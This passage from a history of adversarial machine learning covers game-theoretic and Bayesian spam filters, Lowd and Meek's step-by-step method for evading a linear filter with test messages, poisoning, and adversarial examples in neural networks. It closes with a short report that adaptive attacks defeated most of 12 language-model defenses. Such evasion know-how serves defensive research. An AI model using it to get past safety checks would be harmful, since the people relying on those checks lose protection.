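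For spam, this favors features that are hard for spammers to alter. Kantarcioglu and colleagues mention checking the sender's network address and blocking direct mail from home computers, and contrast both with the words of a message, which anyone can change. That advice is sensible, but the order of moves may make the classifier look better than it is. In the two-trick game, a filter that saw the spammer's choice first would catch everything. Brückner and Scheffer objected that an adversary who reveals his plans in advance contradicts the premise of the problem, while Kantarcioglu and colleagues thought the assumption reasonable for spam because so much spam is publicly available.

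### If nobody knows the opponent's payoffs

All these filters rely on the 2004 paper's assumption that the defender knows the spammer's payoffs, which real spammers have good reason to hide. This is the main criticism that a group of statisticians, including David Rios Insua, Roi Naveiro and Víctor Gallego, have made of the game models from the 2004 paper onward. In their Bayesian alternative, the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims and knowledge, and uses these to predict what he will do.

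Naveiro and colleagues apply this to Dalvi and colleagues' sum over possible originals, so that the filter blocks a message x′ if

$$\sum_x \Pr(\text{spammer turns } x \text{ into } x')\;P(x\mid\text{spam})>t$$

where t depends on how probable x′ is as legitimate mail and on the costs of errors. In the 2004 paper, the first factor is always 0 or 1, because the filter's owner knows exactly what the spammer would do. Here it can be anything in between. To estimate it, a program draws a random set of payoffs, costs and beliefs for the spammer, works out his best move, and repeats this many times. If he turns x into x′ in 300 of 1,000 draws, the factor is 0.3.

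They tested the method on a public collection of 4,601 emails, using 54 words and a spammer who could add at most one. When the spammer's beliefs differed from what the filter assumed, the filter's accuracy stayed above 87% in every setting. But against a spammer who behaved as expected, a filter that allowed for a wide range of beliefs did worse than one that allowed for a narrow range.

The computation grows quickly with the number of words the spammer can add. If a message contains 20 of the 54 words and he can add only one, there are 21 possible originals. With 1,000 draws for each, the filter has to solve the spammer's problem 21,000 times to classify one email. If he could have added any number of the 20, there are about a million possible originals and about a billion problems to solve. Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work by sampling the originals instead of checking them all, and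 by stopping as soon as the answer is clear.

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues extended the approach to classifiers other than naive Bayes and to more than two classes. Their program draws a clean example at random, simulates what the attacker would do with it, and keeps the example if the result resembles the item that arrived. The classifier then averages its predictions over the kept examples.

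They tested this on software described by 76 yes-or-no features, where the classifier had to tell trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs apart. An ordinary classifier labeled 68% of unaltered files correctly. When an attacker could change one feature, its accuracy fell to 52%, while the Bayesian version reached 66%. A cruder defense, which treated every file one change away as equally likely to be the original, stayed at 52%, so the gain came from modeling what the attacker wants. But the test favored the defender, whose probabilities were centered on the attacker's true values.

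Someone still has to choose these probabilities, and the hardest to choose are those for what the attacker expects the defender to do. His expectations depend on what he thinks the defender expects of him, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information, and in practice they stop early and use a rule of thumb. The method also assumes that the attacker maximizes his expected payoff and that the training data are clean. It gives each side only one move, so it improves the prediction within a single round but does not predict where repeated rounds would lead.

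The sampling fails on images because a simulated attack almost never produces anything close to the image received. For neural networks, Gallego and colleagues therefore simulate attacks on the training images instead. They choose the strength and number of steps at random, and train the network to classify the original and altered images alike. The network then classifies new images directly, without trying to reconstruct an original. On handwritten digits, this made a small network substantially more robust to two standard attacks. The training method requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, so other classifiers still need the slower method.

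## Did adversarial machine learning begin with this paper?

Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns* that, to their knowledge, the first seminal work in adversarial machine learning was the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by that of Lowd and Meek. Many papers on attacks against neural networks date the subject to 2014, when it became widely known that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. Biggio and Roli call this date the "primary misconception" about the field and point out that researchers were already holding workshops on the subject in 2007.

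Biggio has a stake in the date because he published attacks before 2014, and he argues in much of the survey that neural network researchers rediscovered older results, including his. But 2014 is clearly too late. Whether 2004 is right depends on whether the field began with an attack, a mathematical model of one, or a defense built on such a model.

### Earlier attacks

Biggio and Roli mention an older attack. *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2002) studied how artificial fingers could deceive fingerprint readers. It is a weak candidate for the start of the field, because a fake finger works by resembling the real one and would also fool a fingerprint reader that used no machine learning.

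Spam provides better examples. In January 2003 the programmer John Graham-Cumming gave a talk about POPFile, his free program for sorting email with naive Bayes. Graham-Cumming (2003), in *The Spammer's Compendium*, reported that spammers seemed to have noticed such programs and started to respond. By August, Paul Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, was seeing spam designed to beat Bayesian filters. He wrote that the tricks weren't working yet and that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

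Graham-Cumming then attacked a machine-learning filter himself and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, seven months before Dalvi and colleagues presented theirs. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random words added. Whenever a copy got through, he used that copy to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add using only the first filter's verdicts.

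Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought this took too much effort to be practical against one person but might be worthwhile against a large group sharing a filter. They also tried a cruder attack on two real filters, adding random words to a short advertisement for a spyware remover. When they added 100 common English words, SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. When they added 100 words picked from a dictionary, it classified none as legitimate but was unsure about 978. The other filter, CRM114, caught every version in both tests.

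"Adversarial Classification" did not contain the first attack, and Dalvi and colleagues don't claim that it did. In the introduction, they treat padding spam with innocent words as a trick that spammers already knew. They also credit earlier researchers with noticing that adversaries adapt, citing Fawcett on spam, a 1997 paper by Fawcett and Provost on fraud, and a 2003 paper by Jensen and colleagues in connection with counter-terrorism. They don't cite Graham-Cumming.

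### The first model and the first defense

The case for 2004 is much better if the field began with a formal model, because none of the rivals above is as systematic. Dalvi and colleagues defined what the spammer gains and loses, worked out his best disguise, and derived a filter from the answer. Graham-Cumming had found by trial and error which words helped spam get past a filter.

Biggio and Roli also call the filter in "Adversarial Classification" the first adversary-aware classifier against evasion attacks, which alter an input at the time of use so that a trained model misclassifies it. They describe the method as "iteratively retraining the classifier on the simulated attacks". That roughly fits the paper's repeated game, but its main filter corrects one probability by working backwards from the message that arrived, without any retraining.

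People now tend to remember the paper for the attack, although its abstract presents the framework and the filter as the contribution. Even Biggio and Roli introduce it as showing, along with the work of Lowd and Meek, that a few careful changes could trick a linear classifier, and they discuss the defense only much later. The attack may have held up better, since it works whether or not the defender has guessed the spammer's costs correctly.

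### Attacking a filter without knowing it

The most direct successor came from the same department a year later. Daniel Lowd, who had commented on a draft of the 2004 paper, and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's probabilities. In their model, the spammer knows which features the filter uses but can learn about their weights only by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks.

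The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. He also has an ideal message, the one that would sell best, and every departure from it has a cost. He has to find a message that passes at the lowest possible cost, or within some factor of it, but he doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter. The number of test messages he uses can grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

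Lowd and Meek proved two guarantees for linear classifiers such as naive Bayes, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

The first guarantee covers features that can take any numerical value. Here the spammer can get within any chosen factor of the lowest cost, such as 1%:

1. He changes the blocked message into the passed one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature he changed must matter to the filter.
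2. He adjusts that feature until the message is almost exactly on the threshold.
3. He changes each of the other features in turn until the verdict flips again. The smaller the change he needs, the larger the feature's weight.
4. He goes back to his ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

The knapsack problem of the 2004 paper disappears, because he can change this one feature by exactly as much as he needs.

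Words are harder to work with because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, and so about as hard in general as the knapsack problem. But if all changes count equally, the spammer can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts from the message that passes and undoes any change it doesn't need in order to pass. He also replaces any two changes with a single new one if the result still passes. He stops when neither step works any more.

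To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose he must lower the spam score by 6, and two changes would be enough. At least one of them must be worth 3 or more. Now suppose his current message has five changes and he can't undo any of them. Any four must then be worth less than 6 in total, so the weakest two are worth less than 3. He can replace those two with the strong one and still get through, so the procedure would not have stopped at five. (If the strong change is already among the five, the proof compares only the changes that the two versions don't share.)

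Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear classifiers, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list. The table gives medians for two of the three lists.

| Filter and word list | Words changed | Cost relative to the cheapest disguise | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
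| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

No disguise took more than 1.5 times the effort of the easiest one. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer never found a word that changed the classifier's decision.

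The spammer can therefore do nearly as well without inside knowledge, but he needs many test messages, and an email provider might well notice 25,000 of them. Lowd and Meek say that they designed the method to be easy to analyze, and that a spammer who knew the domain could manage with far fewer. The disguises were also long. At the 2004 paper's prices, the spammer broke even at 20 words, so at least half of these naive Bayes disguises would have lost him money.

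### From spam to learning systems in general

In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning was suitable for adversarial settings. According to Biggio and Roli, Barreno's group divided attacks into those on the training data and those on a trained model. Dalvi and colleagues had covered only the second kind. Tampering with training data is now called poisoning, and in 2012 Biggio and colleagues published a poisoning attack on support vector machines.

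Some researchers still hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the files. They thought the detector's nonlinearity was protecting it, but Biggio and colleagues suspected that the attack was too simple to evade a nonlinear classifier. In a 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest, and evaded both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

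The 2013 attack also worked when the attacker had no access to the target and trained a substitute on similar data. Biggio and Roli count this among the ideas that neural network researchers later rediscovered. But a version of it appears in the repeated game of 2004, where the spammer trains copies of the classifier.

### The same problem in neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough for a network to misclassify them. For an image x and a chosen wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f answer l:

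$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all m pixel values within their normal range. This problem is very close to minimum cost camouflage, which looks for the lowest-cost rewriting that gets past naive Bayes. Both involve finding the lowest-cost change that moves an input across a decision boundary, and both assume full access to the model.

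The spammer's cost, however, is lost sales, which he weighs against the value of a delivered message, and he doesn't mind if the reader notices the extra words. In the image problem, the cost is a distance between pixel values that stands in for visibility, with no payoff to weigh against it. Szegedy and colleagues were studying networks rather than an attacker. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what the networks had learned, and expected that changing the answer would require visible changes to the object or its background.

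The solutions differ too. Dynamic programming works against naive Bayes because the classifier scores each word separately. A deep network doesn't treat pixels separately, so Szegedy and colleagues had to use an approximate search. They also found that some of the examples fooled other networks. In one test, they trained two networks on separate halves of a collection of handwritten digits. Examples made for the first network, with the changes enlarged, caused a 43% error rate in the second, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

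Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. If a linear classifier takes 10,000 pixels and its weights have an average magnitude of 0.05, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 5. Padding spam with innocent words also works by adding up changes to the score, but it uses a few large changes instead of thousands of tiny ones.

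Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on adversarial examples, generating new ones as it changed. Its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this kind of training as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

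Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct class of x, and the loss L measures how wrong the network is. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that change no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount. The attacker picks the change δ that makes the loss largest, and training adjusts the parameters to keep the average of these losses low. In practice, a program alters each training image in several small steps and then trains the network on the altered images.

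| | Adversary-aware filter, 2004 | Min-max training, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Highest profit after costs | Largest loss for the network |
| Changes allowed | Any, at a price | Free up to a limit, forbidden beyond it |
| Model under attack | The old naive Bayes filter | The network being trained |
| What the defender must know | The attacker's costs and payoffs | The limit on changes |
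| How the defense works | Corrects a probability when a message arrives | Adjusts the parameters in advance |

The most important difference is probably which model the attacker targets. Min-max training assumes an attacker who sees the current network, so it is closer to the Stackelberg filters than to the 2004 filter.

Preparing for the worst case can lower accuracy on unaltered images. When Mądry and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one trained the ordinary way was 95.2% accurate on unaltered images. Their robust network was 87.3% accurate on the same images and 45.8% accurate under the strongest attack they tried. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, the robust network was 98.8% accurate on unaltered images and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack.

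### Influence or rediscovery?

None of these three papers on neural networks cites Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek or Biggio. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who by 1945 was writing about decision rules that minimize the maximum risk. The lack of citations doesn't rule out influence, but Biggio and Roli themselves describe the gradient attacks of 2013 as a parallel discovery from different premises. The 2004 paper looks like the start of the work on spam filters and game models, while the neural network research seems to have started without it.

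Robustness remains unsolved in both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers evasion, poisoning and newer attacks on language models in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, and warns that the available defenses have serious limitations. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapting their attacks to each one. In the original evaluations of most of these defenses, almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.
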